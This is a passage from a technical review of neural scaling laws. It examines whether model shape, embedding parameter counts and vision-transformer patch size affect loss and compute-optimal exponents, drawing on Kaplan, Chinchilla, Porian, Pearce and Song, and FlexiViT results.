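The 6-block model therefore performed about as well as a model on the curve with two thirds as many parameters. It would need about 1.5 times as many parameters to make up the difference.

The same method converts loss into training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the lowest loss reachable with compute C falls as C^(−0.050), when the size of the model is the best one for each budget. This exponent is smaller still, so a given difference in loss corresponds to an even larger factor:

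| Extra loss | Equivalent factor in parameters | Equivalent factor in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| 2% | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| 3% | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| 5% | 1.90 | 2.65 |
| 10% | 3.50 | 6.73 |

A small effect of shape on loss can thus correspond to a large difference in the number of parameters needed to reach the same loss. Few engineers would ignore a choice that saves a third of the parameters, but it appears as only a slight bend in a plot of loss against shape.

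Later measurements give similar conversions between loss and compute. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained language models with 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters under different rules for setting the learning rate and other training options. For a 32-block model, a better rule lowered the loss by 0.7%, which they estimated was equivalent to saving 11.8% of the training compute. For a 179-block model, it lowered the loss by about 2.3%, equivalent to saving 34.4%. That saving is equivalent to having 1.5 times the compute, while the C^(−0.050) law would give about 1.6 times for the same reduction in loss.

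The conversion in parameters may be too low, because Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor. It lets the loss fall to zero as N grows, although they acknowledge that this cannot happen, since no model can predict text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, instead fits

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. Pearce and Song list two published sets of constants, with floors of 1.69 and 1.82 nats. For 1.5 billion parameters and 131 billion tokens, both give a total loss of about 2.3 nats, of which only 0.5 or 0.6 is reducible. A 3% difference in the total is then 12% to 14% of the reducible loss. With either set of constants, a model that is 3% worse performs like one about 1.8 times smaller, compared with 1.5 times on the original curve. This is a rough figure,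 since the constants come from a different text collection and from counts that include the embeddings. It also shows that the same percentage is worth more as models approach the floor.

### The argument in five premises

Designers want to know more than whether a curve fits. They want to know whether they can choose N to suit their budget and then pick whatever shape is convenient. That conclusion needs five premises:

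1. The parameter count should leave out the embeddings.
2. At fixed N, changing the shape changes the loss only a little.
3. The researchers trained each shape about equally well.
4. Compute per token is proportional to N.
5. Pretraining loss stands for the performance one wants.

Given premises 1 to 3, a designer can predict the loss from N. Premise 4 connects N to the resources the model needs, and premise 5 connects the loss to how useful the model is.

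If premise 1 fails, models with equal N differ in size, because the wide, shallow ones have extra parameters that N excludes. This could reverse the results of comparisons between small language models, but it would hardly affect the comparison of the 6-block and 48-block models above, which have 1.54 and 1.56 billion parameters with embeddings included. The premise matters less for images, because vision transformers have no vocabulary table and the patch embedding in ViT-B/16 holds less than 1% of the parameters.

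If premise 2 fails, N no longer predicts the loss, and designers have to search for a good shape at each size. It does fail for very shallow models. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, of models with equal parameter counts. At 41 million parameters, a one-layer model had 1.59 times the perplexity of the best model, which had 5 layers. At 374 million, a one-layer model had 1.99 times the perplexity of the best model, which had 24 layers. These ratios correspond to loss differences of 0.46 and 0.69 nats, many times the 0.07 nats between the 6-block and 48-block models.

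Premise 3 concerns the learning rate and other training settings. If these suited some shapes better than others, a flat curve could hide real differences between shapes, and a dip could reflect the settings rather than the shape. For most runs, Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate by a formula that contains only N. It gives about 0.0003 for both the 6-block and the 48-block model, although the 6-block model is 2.7 times as wide. They suggested that the best rate might also depend on width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that the best learning rate for a simpler network, an MLP trained on small images, shifted about tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 8,192.

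If premise 4 fails, two models with the same N can need different amounts of compute. Kaplan and colleagues left the extra attention arithmetic out of their compute estimate. It is 2% for the 6-block model and 11% for the 207-block model (see the table of shapes), so the deep, narrow model needs somewhat more compute. They also left out the final layer, which turns each vector into a score for every vocabulary entry. That layer adds about 16% to the 6-block model's arithmetic and 5% to the 48-block model's.

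Equal compute does not guarantee equal training time either. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, notes that deeper networks can run more slowly for the same number of operations. A shallower model with a slightly higher loss may therefore need fewer chip-hours to train. For images, premise 4 is not enough to determine compute, since ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have the same N but differ fourfold in compute per image.

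If premise 5 fails, two models with different shapes but the same loss may perform differently on the tasks people use them for. Kaplan and colleagues checked part of this by testing models of about 1.5 billion parameters on other kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and books. Depth had no visible effect on how well the models generalized to these texts, except that a 12-layer model overfitted one collection of books. These tests still measured loss, and the researchers left for later work the question of whether lower loss improves performance on language tasks.

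In *Getting ViT in Shape*, Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023) cite later studies in which shape did matter, both in machine translation and in the tasks language models perform after pretraining. They therefore judged vision transformers by measures such as ten-shot error on ImageNet instead of pretraining loss. Kaplan and colleagues thought it natural to expect similar laws in other models that learn to predict data, and proposed images as a test, but wrote that they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language.

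### Fixed size, fixed compute and cause

Researchers cite these experiments for at least three claims, but Kaplan and colleagues' shape tests directly support only one, that loss depends weakly on shape when N is fixed.

Another claim is that loss depends weakly on shape when *compute* is fixed. This is equivalent to the claim for fixed N if premise 4 holds and every model processes the same number of tokens, because fixing N then also fixes compute. But the same compute can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer, and some shapes may learn faster than others early in training. Kaplan and colleagues ran their shape tests nearly to convergence, where such differences could have faded. With images, a designer can also keep compute fixed by reducing both patch size and N.

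The curve L(N) cannot establish the strongest claim, that N itself causes good performance. When every run uses the same number of tokens, doubling N also doubles the compute, so the improvement could come from either.

Another of their experiments separates the effects of N and compute. A *recurrent transformer* applies the same weights several times in succession, which adds compute without adding parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that such models did slightly better than ordinary transformers with the same N, and slightly worse than ordinary transformers with the same compute. Using each weight more often evidently helps, as does having more separate weights, so neither N nor compute alone determines performance.

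They also tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. With equal N, LSTMs matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. N therefore predicts loss well within one family of architectures but does not determine it across families.

Even among transformers, N predicts performance only when neither the data nor the length of training limits it. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, has 280 billion. Both have 80 layers and used the same training compute, but Chinchilla trained on about four times as many tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0%.

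### "Within reasonable limits"

Kaplan and colleagues claimed that loss depends weakly on shape, but only "within reasonable limits", and their own plots showed exceptions. Comparing their results with EfficientNet, in which depth and width grow by different factors, they wrote that a language model's ratio of width to depth should stay roughly constant as it grows. This means enlarging depth and width by about the same factor, as joint scaling recommends. Their main difference from EfficientNet was that they considered the exact shape unimportant compared with the overall scale.

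Their curves do not identify the best ratio very precisely. From the same plots, Dey and colleagues put the optimum at about 100, while Pearce and Song consider about 40 sensible. Readings can easily differ like this when a curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. The curve is that flat in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which models the loss as one term that falls with width and another that falls with depth.

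*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI split the models across many GPUs, dividing both the layers and the matrices within them, and chose their shapes for computational efficiency and an even division of work among the GPUs. To justify these choices, the paper cites Kaplan and colleagues for the view that the loss is not strongly sensitive to shape "within a reasonably broad range".

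OpenAI used little of that freedom in choosing the shapes of the eight GPT-3 models. Their aspect ratios run from 43 to 129, a threefold range, compared with the 40-fold range that Kaplan and colleagues reported. The smallest model has 12 layers of width 768, the same as ViT-B, and the largest has 96 layers of width 12,288. Extrapolating in size was riskier, because the largest model has more than 100 times as many parameters as any in the shape tests. OpenAI reported no other model of that size with a different shape, so GPT-3's good performance does not show that its shape was a good choice.

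According to Dey and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues' result made it common to fix the ratio of width to depth near 100 in later language models. That result still guides design in distant fields. *Using Transformers to Generate 3-Manifold Triangulations* (2026) trains transformers to generate descriptions of three-dimensional mathematical spaces. In models with about 6.2 million parameters, and with the learning rate tuned separately for each shape, ratios of width to depth from 48 to 139 gave losses within 0.015 of each other. The researchers then used a ratio of 64 for convenience, but noted that tuning it for each run might bring a small gain.

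Some later papers omit the conditions that Kaplan and colleagues placed on their claim. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) attributes to them the view that performance depends mainly on the *total* parameter count, although their curves merged only when they excluded the embeddings. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) quotes them as saying that loss depends "only on the total N and not on the shape", but that sentence does not appear in the 2020 paper. A finding that shape changes the loss by a few percent would refute the quoted claim but would be consistent with what Kaplan and colleagues reported.

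## Whether embedding parameters should be left out of the count

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding tables out of their parameter count because models of different depths then followed a single curve. This choice also changed their estimate of how quickly the best model size grows with compute, which is one reason their advice on model size conflicted with that of DeepMind's Chinchilla study two years later.

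### The vocabulary's share of a model

A language model looks up each input token's vector in a table with one row per vocabulary entry, which takes almost no arithmetic. At the output, it multiplies its final vector by a matrix of the same size to get a score for every entry, which takes as much arithmetic per weight as any other layer. Some models use the same matrix for both steps.

With v entries and width d, each matrix has vd weights. The blocks have about 12ℓd², so they outgrow the vocabulary as the model gets larger. Two models that Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained for *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* show the difference. Both have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens:

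- The smaller model has a width of 1,024, so its table has 50,257 × 1,024 = 51.5 million weights. The model has 76 million non-embedding parameters and 128 million in total, so the table makes up 40%.
- The larger model has a width of 1,536 and a table of 77.2 million weights. It has 510 million non-embedding parameters and 589 million in total, so the table makes up 13%.

The largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288, so an embedding table for this vocabulary would have 0.62 billion weights, compared with 174 billion in the model's blocks.

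If depth and width grow in step, doubling both multiplies the blocks' weights by eight but the table's by only two. The table therefore grows as the cube root of the non-embedding count N, and the total count is

N_T = N + ωN^(1/3),

where ω depends on the vocabulary size and the aspect ratio. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the models in the Chinchilla study, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 and between 44 million and 16 billion parameters. They got ω ≈ 47,500. When they let the fit choose the exponent, it came out at 0.34, very close to one third. With this ω, embeddings make up half of the total at about 10 million non-embedding parameters.

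### How the count moves the exponent

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. The Chinchilla study found C^0.50. With ten times the compute, the best model under the first rule is 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as many tokens, while under the second rule both increase by a factor of 3.2. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, which favoured the second rule.

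Pearce and Song show that the two exponents can describe nearly the same behaviour in different units. They start from the Chinchilla formula for loss, L = E + A/N_T^α + B/D^β, and replace N_T with N + ωN^(1/3) and the number of tokens D with C/(6N), where C, like N, now excludes the embeddings. They then find the N that gives the lowest loss for each C.

The result is not a power law, because its slope on logarithmic axes changes with model size. This is easiest to see in the smallest models, which consist almost entirely of embeddings. In these models, the non-embedding parameter count N grows as the cube of the total count N_T. In Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data, the best N_T grows as C^0.51 and the number of training tokens D as C^0.49, where C is total compute, including embeddings. N then grows as C^1.53, and non-embedding compute, 6ND, grows as C^2.02. N therefore grows as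 non-embedding compute to the power 1.53/2.02, or 0.76.

The table applies their formula for the slope at other sizes, with the same constants:

| Non-embedding parameters N | Embedding share of total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.5% | 0.53 |

The exponent peaks in the middle because each doubling of N starts to enlarge the whole model by more, so it is better to use more of the compute on size. It then falls towards 0.51 as the embeddings become negligible.

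Kaplan and colleagues' models span this whole range. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models across a similar range of sizes and fitted a single power law to the best results. They got an exponent of 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants, both close to 0.73.

The simulation relies on a formula fitted to models with at least 44 million parameters and applies it to models with less than half a million in total. As a check, Pearce and Song trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate settings had less effect: the total-count exponent ranged from 0.46 to 0.58.

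Five tiny models are weak evidence, but a later study of a different architecture had a similar result. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) studied networks whose units send on-or-off signals. The vocabulary matrices made up 15% to 67% of their models' parameters. From the same training runs, they got an exponent of 0.75 when they counted neither vocabulary matrix, 0.62 when they counted only the output matrix, and 0.56 when they counted both. All three versions fitted equally well, so one cannot tell from the quality of the fit which count is right.

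Pearce and Song advise researchers to report total parameters and total compute. They argue that embeddings do more than convert tokens into vectors of the right length, since other researchers have found meaningful structure in them. They also recommend including a floor in any formula that relates loss to compute.

### Last-layer compute, warmup and tuning

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) studied the same discrepancy by experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained 16 sizes of model, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two text collections. They first reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' law and then corrected one feature of the set-up after another:

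| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuned optimizer, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last drops the decay.

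The *last layer* is the output matrix. Leaving it out of the count excludes about 8% of the weights used in arithmetic in the largest model and 94% in the smallest, so the small models appear to need far less compute than they do.

*Warmup* is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models should have finished training before warmup ended, so they had to process more tokens than was best for them. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's parameter count.

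Batch size caused a similar problem. With half a million tokens in every batch, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues therefore chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size.

The Chinchilla study had suggested that the discrepancy came from learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate during training. In these experiments, decay changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the closest match to Chinchilla's 0.50 came from runs without decay.

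The two papers agree that the treatment of the vocabulary was a major cause and that decay was not, but they disagree about how much remains to be explained. Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of the gap between 0.50 and 0.73 to which parameters were counted and to the use of small models. Porian and colleagues found that counting the last layer accounts for 38% of the total drop on RefinedWeb and 48% on OpenWebText2, though these shares might have differed if they had made the corrections in another order.

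The disagreement arises partly because the two teams set out to explain different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then reduced it to 0.73 after estimating the compute each run would have needed with smaller batches. Porian and colleagues started from 0.88, and Pearce and Song from 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the old count, they got 0.72. They note that Pearce and Song missed the warmup problem and used about a thousandth of the compute. Pearce and Song regard the two sets of findings as complementary.

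The papers also differ in which parameters they add back to the count. Pearce and Song include every embedding parameter, while Porian and colleagues add only the output matrix, because looking up a row in the input table takes no significant arithmetic. There is a strong case for including the output matrix in any estimate of compute. Whether the input table belongs in a measure of model size depends on how much it improves the model.

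Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) later found that the choice of count mattered much less than tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters under six definitions of size, and each definition gave a reasonable law. With 4 combinations of training settings per model size, they could see no law at all, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. These results concern how well a law fits, so different counts could still give different exponents.

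None of this directly tests whether shape matters. Pearce and Song assume a fixed aspect ratio of about 40 in their derivation, and Porian and colleagues kept theirs between 32 and 64. *Predictable Scale* (2025) varied the aspect ratio and found a broad, flat optimum whether or not embeddings were counted. So the weak effect of shape does not seem to depend on excluding embeddings, at least at the sizes tested.

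### What embedding parameters are worth

Several studies indicate that embeddings add to a model's ability, so leaving them out of the count may not be right at every size. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) compared vocabularies of 4,000 to 96,000 tokens at equal compute and found that larger models do best with larger vocabularies. The best number of vocabulary parameters grew as about the 0.83 power of the number of other parameters. For Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with a vocabulary of 32,000, the study predicted a best size of at least 216,000. In 3-billion-parameter models, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens at equal compute raised the score on a set of science questions from 29.1 to 32.0.

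The extra weights account for only part of that gain. A larger vocabulary also splits the same text into fewer tokens, so a model can process more text for the same compute.

Newer designs separate the two effects. They keep the ordinary tokens and add a large input table of *n-grams*, or short runs of tokens. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a 400-million-parameter model a table with 12.8 million entries, and the model matched the training loss of an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters. The table holds billions of weights, but training slowed by less than 5%. In a separate test on an artificial language, predicting three characters at once improved a larger model and harmed a smaller one, while reading three at once helped both. Input and output vocabularies may therefore need different sizes.

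Rare entries limit what such tables can add. When Yu and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of 2 million on 100 million tokens, only 7.3% of the entries received more than 100 updates, compared with 97.6% with a vocabulary of 32,000. They avoided the problem by using a second transformer to compute the n-gram vectors during training, then storing the results in a table.

Two studies from 2026 applied the idea to much larger models. Both used a *mixture of experts*, a model with many alternative MLPs that runs only a few of them for each token. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues kept total parameters and compute per token fixed and replaced some of the experts with lookup tables. The loss was lowest when tables took 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token. In a 9.9-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 1.725 to 1.711.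 In *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues put over 30 billion of a model's 68.5 billion parameters into embeddings, and it outperformed a mixture of experts of the same total size. They advise against giving embeddings more than half of the parameters.

These two studies compare tables with mostly inactive experts. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, compared tables with ordinary weights by adding n-gram tables to standard transformers and calculating how large a plain model would need to be to reach the same loss. When the tables added roughly as many parameters as the model already had, a 16-million-parameter model performed like a plain one 1.34 times its size, and a 349-million-parameter model performed like one only 1.16 times its size. Each added parameter was equivalent to about 0.31 of an ordinary one in the smaller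 model and 0.14 in the larger.

Much larger tables helped less per parameter. One model with 1.07 billion parameters, nearly all in its tables, had a higher loss than a plain model with 107 million. Choosing the learning rate separately for models with and without tables cut the measured benefit by 34% to 54%, so comparisons that use one training recipe for both, such as Huang and colleagues', may overstate the benefit. Kocur used only one collection of texts, printed in Polish before 1918, and n-gram tables may differ in value from an ordinary vocabulary table.

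On this evidence, neither count measures capacity exactly. The non-embedding count gives an embedding parameter no weight, and the total count gives it the same weight as any other parameter. Kocur's estimates lie between the two and change with size, so it is safest to report both counts for small language models.

### Images have no vocabulary

In a vision transformer, the two counts are almost identical. With 16-pixel patches, the patch embedding has only 768 rows, where a language model's table might have 50,257. With so few rows, embeddings would make up half the parameters only in a model with fewer than 100,000 weights. The table shows how few parameters they account for in real models. It also shows the size of a classifier over 29,593 classes, about the number of labels in Google's JFT-3B image set:

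| Model | Blocks | Patch embedding and positions | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 5.3M | 0.19M | 5.7M |
| ViT-B/16 | 85M | 0.74M | 22.7M |
| ViT-G/14 | 1,840M | 1.4M | 49.2M |

The patch embedding and position vectors make up under 1% of the parameters in ViT-B/16 and under 0.1% in ViT-G, so including them in the count would hardly change a fitted scaling exponent.

Image generators that predict a picture piece by piece, as a language model predicts text, can be an exception. Porian and colleagues point out that a 2020 study of such models by Henighan and colleagues also left out the output layer's compute and found exponents near 0.73. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) converts that study's image and video laws to total parameters using Pearce and Song's method.

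The final classification layer is the part of an image classifier most like a language model's output matrix. In ViT-G it adds less than 3% to the parameter count. It runs once per image, while a language model's output matrix runs for every token, so it needs only about 0.1 GFLOPs of ViT-G's 965. Leaving it out of the compute count therefore cannot cause the error that Porian and colleagues found in language models.

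The classifier does matter for the parameter counts of very small models. With this many classes, Ti/16 has more weights in its classifier than in all its blocks, so including the classifier would double the model's size on a plot. The usual figure of 5.5 million parameters for Ti/16 excludes the classifier.

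## Patch size, which adds compute without adding parameters

The fourth premise of the argument for N was that compute per token is proportional to N. With text, N therefore nearly determines the compute of a training run, because developers usually fix the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, before they choose the model's dimensions, so a document has the same number of tokens however deep or wide the model is. With images, the designer also chooses the number of tokens by setting the patch size, so compute can increase many times over while N stays the same.

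### Four models trained on the same images

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained Base and Large models with two patch sizes for seven passes over JFT-300M and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet:

| Model | N | Tokens per image | Training compute (exaFLOPs) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 85M | 49 | 55 | 80.73% |
| ViT-L/32 | 302M | 49 | 196 | 84.37% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85M | 196 | 224 | 84.15% |
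| ViT-L/16 | 302M | 196 | 783 | 86.30% |

N does not predict accuracy across patch sizes. ViT-B/16 has the same N as ViT-B/32 but processes four times as many tokens, and it is 3.4 points more accurate. ViT-L/32 has about 3.5 times the N of either model, and it is 3.6 points more accurate than ViT-B/32 but only 0.2 points more accurate than ViT-B/16. Training compute predicts accuracy much better, as the first ablation suggested.

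These results refute the claim that N alone governs accuracy, but they are weak evidence that compute does, because the near-tie between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 depends on the amount of pretraining data. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 reached 83.97% and ViT-L/32 reached 80.99%. After pretraining on ImageNet alone, they reached 77.91% and 71.16%, even though both trained for 300 passes and the ratio of their compute was therefore about the same as before.

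The tie also depends on the test. With JFT-300M pretraining, ViT-B/16 was 0.6 points ahead on a version of ImageNet with cleaned-up labels, while ViT-L/32 was 0.65 points ahead on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The two models were trained with different learning rates, and each has only one pretraining result, so a gap of 0.2 points could easily be noise.

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) makes a larger comparison, using twelve image generators in four sizes with three patch sizes each. Patch size is measured in cells of a compressed version of the image, not pixels. The paper scores the models by FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Models with similar compute per image had similar scores, even when one was a small model with patch size 2 and the other a larger model with patch size 4. However, models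 that differed only in patch size still performed differently after the same total training compute.

### Where attention starts to dominate

Smaller patches increase compute faster than they increase the number of tokens. Halving a patch's side multiplies the number of tokens by 4 and the pairwise attention compute by 16 (*Foundations of the Scaling Law*, 2026). At ordinary patch sizes, pairwise attention is a small part of the compute, but its ratio to the rest, n/(6d) for n tokens and model width d, grows with n.

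The table shows this calculation for ViT-B with 224-pixel images. The last column gives an estimate from *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) of how long a model of this size would take for one pass over ImageNet on a single A100 GPU.

| Patch side in pixels | Tokens | Pairwise attention relative to the rest | Forward GFLOPs per image | GPU hours per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
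| 16 | 196 | 4% | 35 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 784 | 17% | 156 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 3,136 | 68% | 895 | 9.79 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 272% | 7,930 | 80 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 1,089% | 101,000 | 968 |

Halving the patch size from 16 pixels to 8 multiplies the compute by 4.5, close to the fourfold increase in tokens. Halving it from 2 pixels to 1 multiplies the compute by almost 13. The estimated hours rise nearly in proportion to the compute, with single-pixel patches taking about 2,900 times the operations of 16-pixel patches and about 2,700 times the hours.

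In wider models, the pairwise part of the compute overtakes the rest at a higher token count: 4,608 for ViT-B, 6,144 for ViT-L and 36,864 for ViT-22B. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues timed their models on TPUs, the squared growth was barely starting to show, even for the largest models and images. Memory can be the tighter limit. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) reports that a standard vision transformer runs out of GPU memory at around 3,000 tokens, or 4-pixel patches, although newer attention software such as FlashAttention raises that limit by using much less memory.

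### From 16-pixel patches to single pixels

Wang and colleagues tested whether accuracy keeps rising as patches shrink all the way to one pixel. They used two kinds of model. One was DeiT-Base, a ViT-B trained with a recipe designed for ImageNet's modest size. The other was Adventurer, which replaces attention with Mamba, an operation whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. They trained the DeiT models for 300 passes over ImageNet and limited them to 4,096 tokens, leaving the longer sequences to Adventurer. The columns give ImageNet accuracy in percent for each patch size:

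| Model and image size | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, 64 pixels | 68.2 | 76.9 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| DeiT-Base, 128 pixels | 78.1 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 82.9 | – |
| Adventurer-Base, 128 pixels | 79.0 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Adventurer-Base, 224 pixels | 82.6 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.6 |

Accuracy rose at every step in every row. In the last cell, each pixel of a 224 × 224 image is its own token, so a model with about 100 million parameters processes 50,176 tokens. That result comes from Adventurer, and nobody has shown it for a vision transformer with ordinary attention at this image size. The gains shrink quickly. Adventurer gained 2.0 points at 224 pixels, with 1.3 from the first halving of the patch size and 0.1 from the last, which took about four times as many GPU hours as the step before.

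Smaller patches also helped on tasks that need finer detail. On ADE20k, a segmentation benchmark, shrinking the patches from 16 pixels to 2 raised Adventurer-Base's score from 44.0 to 46.8 points. The model had no decoder, the extra network that usually turns an encoder's output into a label for each pixel, but with 2-pixel patches it beat a 16-pixel model that had one, which scored 45.7. On COCO, an object detection benchmark, the score rose from 44.1 with 64-pixel patches to 50.3 with 4-pixel patches.

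Wang and colleagues compared using extra compute for smaller patches with using it for more parameters. With 128-pixel images, ViT-Base/8 needs about 46 GFLOPs per image and ViT-Large/16 about 39. Up to this point, the two approaches raised accuracy by similar amounts per FLOP, much like the near-tie on JFT-300M. Beyond it, adding parameters was much less effective. Adventurer stopped improving at around 760 million parameters, while smaller patches continued to help.

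This advantage may be due to the small training set. All of these models were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, where ViT-L/32 also fell far behind ViT-B/16. Extra weights make it easier for a model to memorise a small dataset, and smaller patches add almost no weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that larger vision models often need better data and more careful tuning, and they used the same training settings for every patch size. The result could be different with billions of images.

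Shrinking the patches and enlarging the model also work together. With 128-pixel images, a Tiny Adventurer with 4-pixel patches reached 80.4%, while a Large one with 16-pixel patches reached 79.8%. The Large model with single-pixel patches did best, at 83.1%. This supports enlarging several dimensions at once, though the gains partly overlap, since shrinking the patches from 16 pixels to 1 added 8.1 points to the Tiny model and 3.3 to the Large one.

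### More detail or just more compute

Smaller patches give the model more tokens to compute with, and each token describes a smaller area. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects by keeping 16-pixel patches and creating extra tokens by interpolation, so the added tokens contained no new information.

For DeiT-Base with 128-pixel images, going from 64 tokens to 1,024 in this way raised accuracy from 78.1% to 78.2%. By the formulas for forward compute, this takes about 19 times the arithmetic. Using 4-pixel patches, which also give 1,024 tokens, raised accuracy to 82.3%. Neither compute nor N alone therefore explains accuracy. Compute predicts accuracy across patch sizes only because the extra tokens normally carry finer detail.

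In the Base model, a 16×16-pixel patch contains 768 numbers and the token has length 768, so the patch embedding has room to keep all of them. This makes Wang and colleagues' conclusion that large patches destroy information doubtful for that model. Smaller patches may instead help because attention can compare details that would otherwise share one token. Narrower models unavoidably lose some information. *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026) notes that compression is stronger when patches are larger and the model is narrower, which may be one reason the Tiny model gained more than the Large one.

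Using larger images is another way to get more tokens. Adventurer-Base gets 784 tokens from either 448-pixel images with 16-pixel patches or 224-pixel images with 8-pixel patches, but it was 0.4 points more accurate with the larger images. The average ImageNet photograph measures about 490 × 430 pixels, so shrinking it to 224 discards detail that no patch size can recover. Enlarging images beyond their original size did not improve accuracy further.

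Smaller patches do not always help. In *Navigating Scaling Laws*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained a small vision transformer with 6 blocks of width 256 on 120-pixel images from ImageNet-21k. Patches of 6 pixels gave a slightly lower ten-shot error than 8-pixel patches but needed far more compute. With 4-pixel patches the model got worse, and the fitted curve levelled off at a higher error, so longer training would not have closed the gap. This conflicts with the steady gains in the Wang study. The two studies differ in data, training recipe and test, and neither shows which of these explains the conflict.

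### One set of weights for many patch sizes

Halving the patch size leaves N unchanged but usually requires training a new model. In *FlexiViT*, Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found a way to run the same weights at many patch sizes. They started from a gap like the ones above: ViT-B/8 reaches 85.6% on ImageNet with 156 GFLOPs per image, and ViT-B/32 reaches 79.1% with 8.6 GFLOPs, although ViT-B/32 has slightly more parameters.

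Only the patch embedding and the position vectors depend on the patch size. The position vectors form a grid, which software can resize like an image. The patch embedding is harder to resize. Each entry of a token is a dot product xᵀw between the patch's pixels x and a set of weights w. If both the patch and the weights are simply enlarged to twice their side length, the sum has four times as many terms, so the token becomes about four times as large as those the blocks were trained on.

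FlexiViT instead looks for new weights that leave the token unchanged. Let B be the matrix that enlarges a patch, so that the larger patch is Bx. The new weights w′ must satisfy (Bx)ᵀw′ = xᵀw for every patch x. The solution is

w′ = B(BᵀB)⁻¹w,

because xᵀBᵀB(BᵀB)⁻¹w = xᵀw. This is exact when the patch gets larger. When it gets smaller, some detail is lost, and the same method gives the closest match on average for random pixel values.

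Even with resizing, an ordinary vision transformer quickly loses accuracy as the patch size moves away from the one used in training. Beyer and colleagues therefore chose a patch size at random, from 8 to 48 pixels, at every training step. The resulting model matched two separately trained models, one with 16-pixel patches and one with 30-pixel patches, at the size each was trained on, and beat them at every other size.

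A related problem affects models that receive larger images than they were trained on, at the same patch size. Attention weights sum to one, so each token gets a smaller share when there are more of them. In *Spread Too Thin*, Bruce (2026) gave 11 public models sixteen times their usual number of patches. Multiplying the attention scores by a correction factor recovered some of the lost accuracy, but no model regained all of it.

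With FlexiViT, a user can choose the amount of compute after training. Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a grid of 8 × 8 patches, where it reached 81.8% on ImageNet. The same weights reached 85.3% on a grid of 24 × 24, with no further training, so parameter count could not predict the difference. For object detection, however, the smallest patches were not always the best, and beyond a certain point switching to a wider model was more effective than shrinking the patches further.

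### Changing patch size during training

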